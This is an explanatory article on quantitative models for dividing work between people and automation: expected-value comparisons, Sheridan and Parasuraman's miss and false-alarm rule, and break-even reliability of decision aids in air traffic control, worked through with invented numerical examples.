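# Models that weigh the routine benefits of automation against the cost of recovering from its failures

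## The decision the models address

Anyone who designs a cockpit, a control room or a robot must decide how to divide the work between a machine and a person. Giving the machine more usually makes ordinary operation faster and more accurate. It can also leave the person less able to step in when the machine fails, which happens rarely but may have serious consequences. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have built quantitative models of this trade-off. Some models assign a value to each outcome and compute which design has the best average result. Others simulate the operator and predict how likely a person is to detect a failure, or how long that will take.

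*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares two ways of helping an operator steer a robotic arm, like those astronauts operate, past an obstacle. One displays the recommended path as an orange line on the screen for the operator to follow by hand. The other uses an autopilot to drive the arm along the same line while the operator watches. Both depend on the same coordinates, and if those are wrong, the line leads into a table and someone has to notice in time. An operator steering by hand is probably already watching where the arm goes, but one who has sat through a long series of flawless automatic runs may not be. The designer has to decide whether the autopilot's better performance on ordinary runs outweighs any added harm when the coordinates are wrong.

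### The terms

*Degree of automation* means how much of a task's sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does in place of the person. Wickens illustrates it with a cockpit aid for avoiding mid-air collisions. The aid can show the pilot all nearby traffic, or only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. It can go further and offer a choice of maneuvers ("climb or turn left"), or pick one and perhaps carry it out. The degree rises when the machine helps decide what to do rather than only assess the situation, and when it does more of the work at either stage.

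Engineers often describe the second of these increases with a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a simplified version. At step 4 the computer suggests one action, at step 5 it executes that action if the person approves, at step 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at step 10 the computer acts on its own and ignores the person. Inagaki places TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, at step 4. When it issues a voice alert to climb, the pilots are supposed to start climbing within five seconds, but the system has no mechanism for flying the maneuver itself, and pilots who are certain that the alert is wrong may disregard it. The steps are only ranks, and going from 4 to 5 may not be as large a change as going from 9 to 10, so a designer cannot simply put "degree of automation" into a formula as a number.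 The formula can instead include the consequences of choosing one particular design over another.

*Routine performance* is how well the person and machine perform together while the automation works as intended. For the arm, it might be measured by how long a move takes and how far the arm strays from the path.

*Failure response* is how quickly and how well the person notices, understands and corrects an automation failure. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, describe a 1994 case in which it failed completely. An ATR-72 airliner near Chicago had gathered ice on its wings, more on the right than on the left. The crew could see the ice but did not know that the autopilot was working against a tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached the limit of what it could correct, it disengaged, the aircraft rolled sharply to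 the right, and the surprised crew never regained control. The autopilot disengaged by design, but the event still counts as an automation failure here because Wickens uses "failure" both for software and hardware faults and for cases where the automation behaves in a way the operator would not expect from his understanding of it.

*Situation awareness* is the person's knowledge of what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. In 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 lost situation awareness over the Florida Everglades. They were all busy with a faulty landing-gear light while the autopilot's altitude hold was off, and the aircraft descended slowly until it crashed into the swamp. Sheridan and Nadler count poor feedback from the automation among the major causes.

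*Workload* is the mental and physical demand that a task places on a person. In one of Inagaki's examples, a car's lane-keeping system detects the white lines on the road and adds some torque to the steering, which is meant to reduce the driver's workload.

*Complacency* means checking automation too little because it has been reliable. Wickens's example is a China Airlines 747 that lost an engine near California in 1985. The autopilot held the wings level by steering against the uneven thrust. The pilot, whose hands were off the controls, missed two signs of this, the turned control wheel and the falling speed. He recovered the aircraft at 9,500 feet. Complacency explains at most part of what happened. Sheridan and Nadler also blame a fatiguing flight, forgotten training and a lack of instrument indications. It is much easier to call an operator complacent after an accident than to predict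 how complacent one will be.

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 100 chance of a $500 repair bill has an expected cost of $5.

### The basic comparison

Let *p* be the probability that the automation fails on a given operation, and assume for now that it is the same for both designs. The assumption is reasonable for the robotic arm, where one set of wrong coordinates spoils the guidance line and the autopilot alike. Each design then has an expected value per operation of

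(1 − *p*) × value of a routine operation − *p* × average cost of a failure.

Subtracting the display's figure from the autopilot's gives the condition under which more automation pays:

(1 − *p*) × routine gain > *p* × added failure cost.

The routine gain is how much more an ordinary operation is worth with the autopilot than with the display. The added failure cost is how much more an average failure costs with the autopilot than with the display. Both quantities are differences between the two designs. If a kind of failure would cost $1 million under either design because no operator could catch it in time, it does not affect the choice between them, however alarming it is.

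Most of the added failure cost usually comes from a change in the operator's chance of recovering. In the simplest case a failure either ends in recovery, at no cost, or does not, at cost *C*. If the operator fails to recover with probability *m*, then

added failure cost = (*m* with the autopilot − *m* with the display) × *C*.

Situation awareness affects the comparison through *m*. An operator who knows what the arm is doing and where it will go next has a better chance of stopping it, while complacency lowers that chance. Neither needs a separate cost, because a designer who added $5 per operation to the autopilot's cost for "lost awareness" and also added the cost of the resulting extra accidents would count the same harm twice.

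Workload relief belongs in the routine gain. If the autopilot frees the operator to do other useful work, the value of that work is part of the autopilot's benefit. But the operator may give that work the attention that would have caught a failure, so one design change can raise both the routine gain and *m*. Including both effects isn't double counting, because the operator gets more work done on ordinary days but also misses more of the failures that occur.

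In this literature, the *lumberjack effect* is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and worsens the failure response. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The comparison doesn't assume the claim is true, and if *m* is the same for both designs, the right-hand side is zero.

Comparing costs is an old way of dividing work between people and machines. Inagaki describes economic allocation, a strategy that gives a function to a human operator whenever automating it would cost more than hiring one. He objects that the strategy ignores human characteristics. The expected-value comparison answers part of this objection, since *m* depends on the people and on the job the design leaves them. The comparison can also give different answers for different parts of a job. Pilots often fly the takeoff by hand and give both lateral and vertical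 navigation to the automation in cruise. The failure probability, the gain and the chance of recovery may all differ between those phases, so a designer can make the comparison separately for each.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that the autopilot saves $20 per operation compared with the display, and that the automation fails once in 10,000 operations. A failure costs $1 million if the operator misses it and nothing if the operator notices it. The probability that an operator misses a failure is 0.2 with the display and 0.6 with the autopilot.

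The expected failure loss per operation is $20 with the display (1/10,000 × 0.2 × $1,000,000) and $60 with the autopilot (1/10,000 × 0.6 × $1,000,000). The autopilot therefore adds $40 of expected loss to each operation but saves just under $20 ($20 × 0.9999), so it costs more than it saves on average.

The break-even point is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal. An average failure costs $400,000 more with the autopilot, so

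(1 − *p*) × $20 = *p* × $400,000,

which gives *p* = 20/400,020, or about 1 in 20,000. If failures are rarer than that, the autopilot pays.

With *p* held at 1 in 10,000, the autopilot would become worth using if the saving rose to about $40 per operation, the cost of a missed failure fell to about $500,000, or the autopilot's miss rate fell from 0.6 to just under 0.4. The miss rate is probably the most interesting to a designer, because it depends on the display and the training as well as on the autopilot. Wickens argues that making the automation transparent, with a display that shows what it is doing and why, can restore much of the operator's response to failures without giving up the routine benefit. If such a display cut the miss rate to 0.3, the added loss would be $10 and the autopilot would bring a net gain of about $10 per operation.

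Designers can easily underestimate or overestimate the added cost of failures. A designer who assumes that operators will catch failures as well with the autopilot as with the display uses 0.2 for both designs, finds no added failure cost, and concludes that the autopilot has a net benefit of $20 per operation. This mistake reverses the decision. A designer who counts the full $1 million for every autopilot failure gets an expected loss of $100 per operation, when the true difference is $40. This mistake doesn't change the decision here, but it would if the autopilot saved $60 per operation.

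The $20 routine gain needs as much scrutiny as the miss rates. In the example, $12 of it might be time saved on the task itself and $8 the value of other work the operator can now do. The $8 exists only if the autopilot relieves the operator. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on partial automation in cars, with some studies reporting workload at about the level of manual driving. Without that relief, the routine gain drops to $12 and the break-even failure probability to about 1 in 33,000.

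### What the designer must estimate

The example needed five inputs, and they come from different places.

| Quantity | In the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per operation | 1 in 10,000 | Failure records or engineering analysis; the decision rules require it as an input |
| Routine gain | $20 | Operator simulations can predict time, accuracy and workload; the decision rules need these in money or another common unit |
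| Chance of missing a failure, with the display | 0.2 | Operator simulations or experiments |
| Chance of missing a failure, with the autopilot | 0.6 | Operator simulations or experiments |
| Cost of a missed failure | $1 million | The values that the designer gives to the decision rules |

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a rule for deciding whether a human or automation should detect failures. The user must specify in advance how probable a failure is, how often the human and the automation each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and what right and wrong decisions are worth. The rule then shows which of the two to prefer.

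Operator simulations use features of the design, such as how visible a fault is on the screen or how much of the task the machine performs, to predict what the operator will notice and how long recovery will take. They don't assign costs to these outcomes. If a simulation showed that operators would miss three times as many failures with an autopilot, a designer would still need to know what the failures cost and what the autopilot saves before deciding whether to install it. Jamieson and Skraaning also have reservations about whether it is practical to use empirical data to predict task performance in any reasonably complex system.

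The failure probability is hard to estimate for both kinds of model, because failures this rare seldom occur in a trial of ordinary length. It also affects which miss rate the designer should use. At the rate in the example, an operator who performs 20 operations a day would encounter a failure about once in 500 working days. Nearly every failure would then come as a surprise, and Wickens notes that people respond particularly badly to the first one. A miss rate from an experiment in which the automation fails every few minutes is therefore likely to be too low. The miss rate may also rise over the years, because operators who rarely do the task by hand lose some of the skill they would need to take over.

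The example also simplifies recovery by considering only whether operators miss a failure. Curry and Gai (1976), whose work the American research organization MITRE reviews, divided the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and taking corrective action. The chance of recovery is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the one before. Suppose operators detect failures with the probabilities in the example (0.8 with the display and 0.4 with the autopilot), then succeed nine times in ten at each of the other two steps. Recovery falls to about 0.65 with the display and 0.32 with the autopilot. The added expected loss shrinks from $40 to about $32, because some of the failures that only the display's operators notice now end badly anyway. If the autopilot also leaves operators understanding the system less well, so that they identify only six faults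 in ten, its recovery rate drops to about 0.22 and the added loss rises to about $43.

Many simulations produce times, but the comparison needs probabilities. To convert times to probabilities, the designer has to know how long the operator has to correct a failure. If an arm on a wrong path hits the table after eight seconds, the *m* in the formula is the share of failures that operators take longer than eight seconds to correct. With fifteen seconds available, the same operators and the same autopilot would have a lower *m*, and the autopilot might be worth using.

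## Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule for choosing a human or a machine to detect failures

The robotic-arm example included only the failures that the operator misses. Whoever is watching for failures can also stop the arm when nothing is wrong. A needless stop does far less harm than a collision with a table, but it can happen on any ordinary run, and ordinary runs vastly outnumber failures. A designer deciding whether a human or a machine should watch for failures has to weigh both errors. Sheridan and Parasuraman published a criterion for doing this in *Human Factors* in 2000.

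Sheridan and Parasuraman consider only who should detect failures, a narrower question than how much of a job to automate. They use expected value much as it is used in signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether noisy evidence contains a signal. The theory sorts every decision into one of four outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure present | Hit | Miss |
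| No failure | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Only two of the rule's inputs, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, differ between the person and the machine. The failure probability and the values of right and wrong decisions are the same for both.

### The rule

The formulas below are a reconstruction from those inputs, and the paper's own notation may differ. Let *p* be the probability that a failure is present when the detector makes a decision. The miss rate is the share of real failures that the detector doesn't report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free cases in which it raises an alarm anyway. Each detector then has an expected cost per decision of

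*p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that the machine misses fewer failures than the person but raises more false alarms. It has the lower expected cost when

*p* × (human miss rate − machine miss rate) × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × (machine false-alarm rate − human false-alarm rate) × cost of a false alarm.

The left side is what the machine saves by missing fewer failures, and the right side is what its additional false alarms cost.

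The rule doesn't need separate terms for the benefits of correct decisions. If catching a failure is worth $50,000 and missing it costs $450,000, the designer can enter $500,000 as the cost of a miss, because every real failure is either caught or missed. False alarms and correct rejections combine the same way. This works only if a hit is worth the same whether the human or the machine makes it. If the machine usually raises the alarm ten minutes before a person would, its hits may be worth more, and the designer then has to enter the value of hits separately.

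### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a plant checks once an hour whether a cooling pump is failing. The probability of a failure at any one check is 0.001, and shutting down a healthy pump costs $1,000. A human watcher misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm at 1% of the checks on a healthy pump. An automatic detector misses 2% of failures but raises a false alarm at 10% of the checks on a healthy pump.

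| Cost of a miss | Human, expected cost per check | Machine, expected cost per check | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $59.99 | $104.90 | Human |
| $499,500 | $109.89 | $109.89 | Neither |
| $1,000,000 | $209.99 | $119.90 | Machine |

False alarms cost $9.99 per check with the human and $99.90 with the machine, a difference of $89.91. The machine catches 18 more failures in every hundred, and a failure is present at one check in a thousand, so using the machine saves an average of 0.00018 times the cost of a miss per check. This saving equals the extra cost of false alarms when a miss costs $89.91 divided by 0.00018, or $499,500.

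The two costs affect the choice only through their ratio. The machine's false-alarm rate is 9 percentage points higher than the human's, and its miss rate is 18 points lower. Because there are 999 healthy checks for every failure, a miss has to cost more than 499.5 times as much as a false alarm (999 × 9/18) for the machine to be worth using. A manager who can't estimate the cost of a missed failure could still say whether the plant would accept 500 needless shutdowns to prevent one.

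Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss limiting cases. In the simplest case of the reconstructed formula, one detector makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it has the lower expected cost whatever the failure probability and the cost of each kind of error. If the two detectors have the same false-alarm rate, the one that misses fewer failures is better, however small the cost of a miss. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the detector with fewer total errors is better. In the example, the machine makes almost ten times as many errors as the human, because nearly all the errors are false alarms.

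If a miss costs $1 million, the machine is cheaper only when failures occur in more than about 1 in 2,000 checks. Below that rate, the plant should prefer the human, even though the human misses ten times as large a share of the failures, because there are too few failures for the machine's better detection to save more than its false alarms cost. This holds only if the cost of a miss stays the same. The rarest failures are sometimes also the most destructive, and a tenfold increase in the cost of a miss almost exactly offsets a tenfold drop in the failure rate.

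### A disputed reading about time pressure

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 52 papers about human-automation interaction to develop ideas about office automation, attributes a different conclusion to Sheridan and Parasuraman's analysis. According to this review, the analysis of misses and false alarms showed that automation might be better suited to handling a failure when time is critical, and that a human should take over in most other cases.

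The journal article's abstract doesn't report that finding. It lists error rates, costs, benefits and a failure probability as inputs, but not response time. Vu and colleagues cite a conference paper from the same year with nearly the same title, and that version may mention time pressure, so the attribution is doubtful but not disproved. A related expected-value analysis that Inagaki published in 1999 fits the description much better. He considered emergencies with a short window for action, such as an engine failure just before an airliner reaches the speed at which the crew must commit to taking off. In his model, the automation had control when the human could not respond effectively within the window, and the human had control otherwise.

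The conclusion also doesn't follow from the miss and false-alarm rule. At $1 million per miss, the pump detector beats the human even when there is no time limit. Time pressure can raise the human's miss rate, as it did with the robotic arm, which usually favors the machine. But the human's miss rate might be high for other reasons, and a high miss rate counts the same whatever its cause.

### Error rates that move

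The rule treats each detector's two error rates as fixed, but a human's rates vary with the person's state. Operators tire after long hours and may struggle under time pressure, so Inagaki objects to any design that permanently gives a function to whichever of the human or machine is better at it. Suppose the pump watcher misses 20% of failures when rested and 40% at the end of a long shift, with no change in false alarms. The break-even cost of a miss then falls from $499,500 to about $237,000. If a miss costs $400,000, the plant should use the human early in the shift and the machine later. The formula can handle this if the designer applies it separately to each condition, which requires a pair of error rates for each.

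The rates also depend on the kind of failure. According to MITRE's *Lessons lost*, Curry and Gai linked errors in responding to failures with workload-induced stress in operators who lack information. They thought the problem was worse for continuous failures than for discrete ones, and worse when the frequency or variance of a reading falls than when it rises. Operators may therefore miss a pump slowly losing pressure more often than one that stops suddenly. A single rate of 20% would average over whatever mixture of faults the test included.

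The machine's rates are adjustable, and this may matter more. An automatic detector usually raises an alarm when some measurement, such as vibration, crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates this setting from sensitivity, the detector's underlying ability to tell a failing pump from a healthy one. In the standard version, the evidence from healthy and failing pumps follows two bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is the distance between their centers in standard deviations. The invented human's sensitivity is about 3.2 and the machine's is about 3.3, so they are almost equally good at the task and differ mostly because the machine has a lower threshold.

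If an engineer raised the machine's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched the human's 1%, the machine would miss about 16% of failures. Its expected cost would then be lower than the human's whatever a miss costs, so the $499,500 break-even point would disappear. With a miss at $1 million, the machine's best setting would give it miss and false-alarm rates of roughly 5% and reduce its expected cost per check from $119.90 to about $95. A human who learned what a miss costs and became readier to raise the alarm could also reduce the human figure from $209.99 to about $113, which is less than the machine's cost at its original setting. A designer who compares a well-adjusted detector with a badly adjusted one may therefore mistake a difference in settings for a difference between human and machine.

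### Costs, probabilities and degrees of failure

The rule also needs known costs, and the value of an alarm can change from one moment to the next. A rule with one fixed value for a hit would not account for that change. In Inagaki's example of an engine fire during an airliner's takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent even if the sensors detect the fire correctly. It may not sound until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it passes the takeoff decision speed. The designers presumably judged that a correct alarm during that time could do more harm than good.

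The failure probability is probably the weakest input. Sheridan and Nadler report that people estimate proportions fairly well unless the probability is close to 0 or 1, and that they tend to treat 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million as much the same. The formula is very sensitive to such differences. If pump failures occur at 1 check in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the break-even cost of a miss drops from $499,500 to $49,500. At 1 in 10,000, it is almost $5 million. An engineer whose estimate of the probability is off by a factor of ten will often choose the wrong detector, even if every other input is correct.

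The rule also assumes that a failure is either present or absent. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that in many real settings the definition of a signal varies with context and over time. A bearing can be slightly worn, badly worn or about to seize, and the operator's response can range from making a note in the log to shutting the pump down. They give each event a value between clear absence and clear presence of a signal, rate each response in a similar way, and divide every case among the four outcomes instead of assigning it to one.

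Suppose a worn bearing counts as 0.7 of a failure and the operator's response counts as 0.4 of a full alarm. One simple way to divide the case is to count 0.4 of it as a hit, since the response covers that much of the problem. The uncovered 0.3 is a miss, and the remaining 0.3 is a correct rejection. The designer can add up these fractions over many cases to get the miss and false-alarm rates for the cost formula.

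These fractional rates don't measure what a miss costs. Two detectors may both miss 20% of failures, but if one overlooks only slight wear and the other overlooks pumps about to seize, the first is much better for the plant. The formula scores them equally if the designer uses the same average cost for both. The designer can avoid this and keep the arithmetic simple by splitting failures into a few grades of severity, each with its own probability, miss rate and cost.

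### When a person supervises the machine

The most doubtful assumption is that one detector acts alone. Sheridan and Nadler say the root problem of automation is that people think it simply replaces the human. In practice, the human becomes a supervisor who plans, programs the computer, monitors it, steps in when it fails and learns from experience. A plant that installs the pump detector will probably keep an operator in the control room, so it also has to consider how the operator and the detector work together.

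A choice between human and machine leaves out combinations of the two, which can have a lower expected cost than either alone if their errors are independent. If the plant shuts the pump down only when the machine raises an alarm and the human confirms it, false alarms fall to 0.1% of healthy checks, while misses rise slightly to 21.6%. With a miss at $250,000, the expected cost is $55.00 per check, about $5 less than the human alone. If either one can order a shutdown, misses fall to 0.4% and false alarms rise to 10.9%. With a miss at $1 million, the expected cost is $112.89 per check, about $7 less than the machine alone.

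In practice, the person's and the machine's errors are seldom independent, because both often look at the same evidence. If both depend on one vibration sensor and it gives a bad reading, both may be wrong. *Systems with Human Monitors* models the pair as two observers of partly correlated noisy channels, with the human checking the machine's alarms before acting. Engineers usually set the machine's threshold to get the best detection and false-alarm rates for the machine alone. The analysis shows that this setting isn't the best one for the pair, whose performance depends heavily on how the human's monitoring strategy interacts with the threshold. So even the carefully adjusted pump detector, with its 5% rate of each error, could be badly adjusted for use with an operator.

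The machine also changes the operator's behavior, but the rule assumes that the human's miss rate and the machine's miss rate don't depend on each other. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), an article on alerting systems, describes two such effects. As false alarms become more frequent, people respond less to the alert when it sounds, which is called the "cry-wolf" phenomenon. As misses become more frequent, people are less confident that nothing is wrong when the alert is silent. The article cites experimental data that tend to support both effects.

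An operator would have good reason to start ignoring the hypothetical pump detector, because it raises an alarm about once every ten hours and only about one alarm in 103 is real. The $119.90 in the example assumes that someone acts on every alarm. If the operator instead ignores half of them at random and no longer checks the pump herself, the plant misses 51% of failures. With a miss at $1 million, the expected cost is then about $560 per check, compared with $210 for a human working without the machine. Ignoring just over one alarm in ten cancels the machine's advantage. Real operators don't ignore alarms at random, and one who looks at the gauges before dismissing an alarm will do better than this, but she will still do worse than the formula predicts if she dismisses some real ones.

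A detector that rarely misses tempts the operator to stop watching for failures herself. Sheridan and Nadler observe that people gain nothing by watching very reliable automation with little downside risk, such as home heating, until it has evidently failed. People also attend less to imperfect automation when they have other work to do, they note. Suppose that either the operator or the machine can shut the pump down, and that the operator, trusting the machine when it raises no alarm, now overlooks 80% of the failures it misses instead of 20%. The expected cost rises from $112.89 to $124.89, about $5 more than with the machine alone, because her false alarms now cost more than her catches save. An operator who watches less would probably raise fewer false alarms as well, so the real loss might be smaller, but either way most of the benefit of adding her is lost. Later models are meant to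 predict the size of this complacency effect.

Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, gives these human effects much more weight. His primary criteria for judging a design are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and his secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the risks of its decisions. The expected-value rule uses reliability and consequences directly, but the primary criteria affect its result only if they change someone's error rates.

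A designer can fix the rule by treating each working arrangement as a separate detector. For example, one detector could be the machine with an operator who confirms its alarms, and another could be the machine with an operator who keeps an independent watch. Each would have a miss rate and a false-alarm rate measured with the person and the machine working together. Sheridan and Parasuraman say that their method can also be used to compare different modes of automation, and this seems a natural way to use it. The measurements would be hard to get, because with one failure per thousand hourly checks, a plant would need 50,000 hours, or more than five and a half years, to observe 50 failures under a single arrangement.

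## How reliable a decision aid must be to pay

Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule uses separate rates for misses and false alarms, but a rougher calculation uses only success rates. It applies to a decision aid, which recommends an action that the operator can accept or reject. It gives the aid's break-even reliability, the share of recommendations that must be right for operators to do as well with the aid as without it.

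Let *r* be the aid's reliability. Operators who use it succeed, on average, at a rate of

*r* × success when the aid is right + (1 − *r*) × success when the aid fails.

The aid breaks even when this average equals the success rate of operators working by hand. Solving for *r* gives

break-even reliability = (manual success − success when the aid fails) ÷ (success when the aid is right − success when the aid fails).

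Air traffic controllers resolve conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers resolve 80% of conflicts without help, 95% when an aid recommends the right maneuver and 55% when it recommends a wrong one. The break-even reliability is (80 − 55) ÷ (95 − 55), or 62.5%. An aid that is right 70% of the time would raise their average success rate to 83%, even though it is right less often than the controllers are on their own.

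An aid that is less than 80% reliable can still improve the controllers' success rate because they don't follow it blindly. If they did, they would resolve every conflict when the aid was right and none when it was wrong, so the break-even reliability would be 80%, the same as their manual success rate. In the example, they still resolve more than half of the conflicts when the aid is wrong.

More skilled operators usually need a more reliable aid to benefit from it. Suppose a stronger controller resolves 90% of conflicts by hand, 97% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. Her break-even reliability is (90 − 55) ÷ (97 − 55), or about 83%. An aid that is right 75% of the time would worsen her performance, though it would help the first group of controllers.

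### Wickens and Dixon's estimate of 70%

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, estimated that a diagnostic aid must generally be about 70% reliable before people perform better with it than without it. Such aids show the operator what is happening and leave the choice of action open. The estimate comes from a linear regression on 35 comparisons from 20 published studies, each pairing an aid's reliability with the difference in performance between people using the aid and people working without it.

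For a single task, the break-even formula also gives a straight line of benefit against reliability, provided that the success rates with right and wrong advice stay the same as reliability changes. In the controllers' example, each additional percentage point of reliability adds 0.4 percentage points to the success rate, and the benefit is zero at 62.5% reliability. But each task and each group of operators has its own line. The 70% figure is where a single line through all of them crosses zero, so it is a reasonable first guess for a new aid, but a poor substitute for measuring the three success rates.

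The figure is also approximate. In his 2021 talk, Wickens puts the threshold at 75%. He describes the conflict detection aids in air traffic control as 70–80% reliable and says that controllers still detect conflicts better with them than without them. An aid that is 72% reliable would fall below the 75% threshold but pass the other version.

Wickens and Dixon found that reliability affected performance more strongly when workload was high. They inferred that busy people depend more on the aid. Greater dependence makes correct advice more useful and wrong advice more harmful, so it could move the break-even point either way. High workload may also reduce how well people do without the aid, which would make an imperfect aid easier to justify. A reliability threshold from a laboratory task with low workload may therefore not apply to a busy shift.

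A single reliability figure for a diagnostic aid can mislead when the event it detects is rare. The hypothetical pump detector is right at about 90% of its hourly checks. A useless detector that never sounded an alarm would be right at 99.9% of them, because only one check in a thousand coincides with a failure. Anyone applying the 70% threshold to an alarm therefore has to look at its misses and false alarms separately.

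Operators may also gain little from an aid that is well above the threshold. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people judged whether a signal was present, sometimes with an automated aid that gave a yes-or-no judgment and an estimate of its certainty. The aid's sensitivity was 3, close to that of the pump detector. With signals present half the time and a balanced setting, such an aid would be right in about 93% of cases. The researchers compared the results with models of combining two sources of information, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. People working with the aid performed close to the level of the least efficient models and used their information much less efficiently than pairs of people did. The researchers interpreted this as strong disuse, meaning that people gave the aid's judgments too little weight.

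Disuse can reduce an aid's benefit without changing the reliability it needs to break even. If the hypothetical controllers ignored half of all recommendations at random and resolved those conflicts by hand, their success rate would be 87.5% with right advice and 67.5% with wrong advice. The break-even reliability would still be 62.5%, but an aid that is right five times in six would improve on manual work by about 4 percentage points instead of 8. If most of the advice they rejected was right, the break-even reliability would also rise. For example, if their success rate were 85% with right advice and still 55% with wrong advice, the aid would have to be right five times in six to break even.

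### The air traffic control experiments

An aid that recommends a maneuver does more of the controller's job than one that only points out a conflict, so a reliability threshold for diagnostic aids may not apply to it. Earlier research on imperfect automation in air traffic control had concentrated on alerting systems. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016) studied resolution aids in an experiment with 24 participants. They concluded that such an aid would help across traffic densities despite its errors, as long as its reliability stayed above the threshold. A 2017 conference paper by Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, extends the finding to both novice and professional controllers.

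*Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides the most useful results for the break-even calculation. Wickens describes combined results from two of Trapsilawati's experiments, with 48 participants, all with air traffic control experience. The aid recommended a maneuver, such as a climb, and the controller could accept or reject it. For several blocks of traffic, every recommendation was right. Then the aid recommended a maneuver that would have put the aircraft in conflict with another. The aid failed this way in one trial in six, so it was about 83% reliable. The main measure was the share of conflicts that controllers resolved without a loss of separation, which occurs when one aircraft enters the protected zone around another.

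Trapsilawati and colleagues found that the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and lowered workload by 46.4% compared with manual work. Performance dropped when the aid first failed, but a display of the aircraft's vertical positions offset the drop by 30%.

These figures give an upper limit on the break-even reliability, though not its exact value. Wickens plots the success rates on a scale from 50% to 100%, so the worst case for the aid is that controllers resolved 100% of conflicts when it was right and only 50% at its first failure. If the 13.7% gain means percentage points and describes trials with right advice, manual success was 86.3%, and the break-even reliability was 36.3 ÷ 50, or about 73%. If the gain is relative to the manual rate, manual success was about 88% and the break-even reliability about 76%. Any other success rates on the scale that fit the reported gain would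 give a lower threshold. The aid's 83% reliability therefore appears to have been enough to raise average success above the manual rate. If the 13.7% gain already included trials with wrong advice, the measured average with the aid was itself higher than the manual rate.

The experiments are weaker as a test of the 70% threshold itself, because Wickens shows results for only two reliabilities, 83% and 100%, both above it. To find out where an aid starts to do harm, researchers would have to give controllers one that was wrong much more often, perhaps on every second or third trial.

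The calculation also assumes that controllers respond to every failure as they did to the first, which surprised them because it followed a long run of perfect advice. If the aid were wrong on every sixth conflict, they would soon learn to check it. They would probably then handle later failures better, which would lower the break-even reliability. In the invented example, raising success with wrong advice from 55% to 70% reduces the break-even reliability from 62.5% to 40%. A success rate measured on first failures describes the early use of an aid, or an aid that fails so seldom that every failure feels like the first.

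The success rate after a first failure is hard to measure precisely because each controller can have only one first failure. Half of the 48 controllers had the vertical display, which leaves 24 first failures without it. If about 55% of those 24 had succeeded, the 95% margin of error would have been roughly plus or minus 20 percentage points. With the other two invented rates unchanged, the break-even reliability could be between about 25% and 75%. The routine rates are easier to measure precisely because each controller can complete many ordinary trials.

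A success rate also measures only part of what the aid is for. Controllers have to deliver aircraft on time as well as keep them apart, and a 46.4% drop in workload may help with both. Suppose a manager values the workload relief, apart from its effect on conflict resolution, as much as resolving another 2 percentage points of conflicts. The invented aid then has to make up 23 points instead of 25, so its break-even reliability falls from 62.5% to 57.5%.

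### Why a reliability threshold is not a safety threshold

At the break-even point, controllers with the aid leave as many conflicts unresolved as they would by hand. In the invented example this is 20%, which no aviation authority would accept. The formula compares the aid with manual work but doesn't measure whether either is safe enough. If a safety standard allowed only 1% of conflicts to go unresolved, even a perfect aid would fail it, because the controllers leave 5% unresolved when the advice is right.

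The formula also gives every unresolved conflict the same weight. One example combines the invented success rates with an aid that is right on 500 of 600 conflicts, as in the experiments.

| | Unresolved by hand | Unresolved with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 500 conflicts with right advice | 100 | 25 |
| 100 conflicts with wrong advice | 20 | 45 |
| All 600 | 120 | 70 |

The aid prevents 75 unresolved conflicts and adds 25. If they all cost the same, it is clearly worth having. If an unresolved conflict costs three times as much on the trials where the aid fails, the 25 additional ones cancel the 75 it prevents, and above that ratio the aid does more harm than good. (With the reliability rounded to 83%, the ratio is about 2.9.)

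This calculation assumes that the trials on which the aid fails are more dangerous for everyone, including a controller working by hand. That would be true if the aid tended to fail in crowded airspace, where a mistake could involve a third aircraft. But the wrong advice might itself create the danger. A controller who accepts bad advice to climb an aircraft may discover the new conflict only after the aircraft has started to move, with less time left to fix it. In that case, the 20 conflicts left unresolved by the controller working by hand would be only as serious as usual, and the aid would stop being worthwhile at a ratio of about 2.1.

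If the extra danger belongs to the trial, as in the first version, the break-even condition becomes

*r* × gain when the aid is right = (1 − *r*) × loss when the aid fails × cost ratio.

The gain here is 15 percentage points of success and the loss is 25. The comparison is the same as for the robotic arm, with 1 − *r* as the probability of failure. The reliability the aid needs rises quickly with the cost ratio.

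| Cost of an unresolved conflict when the aid fails, relative to other trials | Break-even reliability | Wrong advice no more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 1 in 2.7 |
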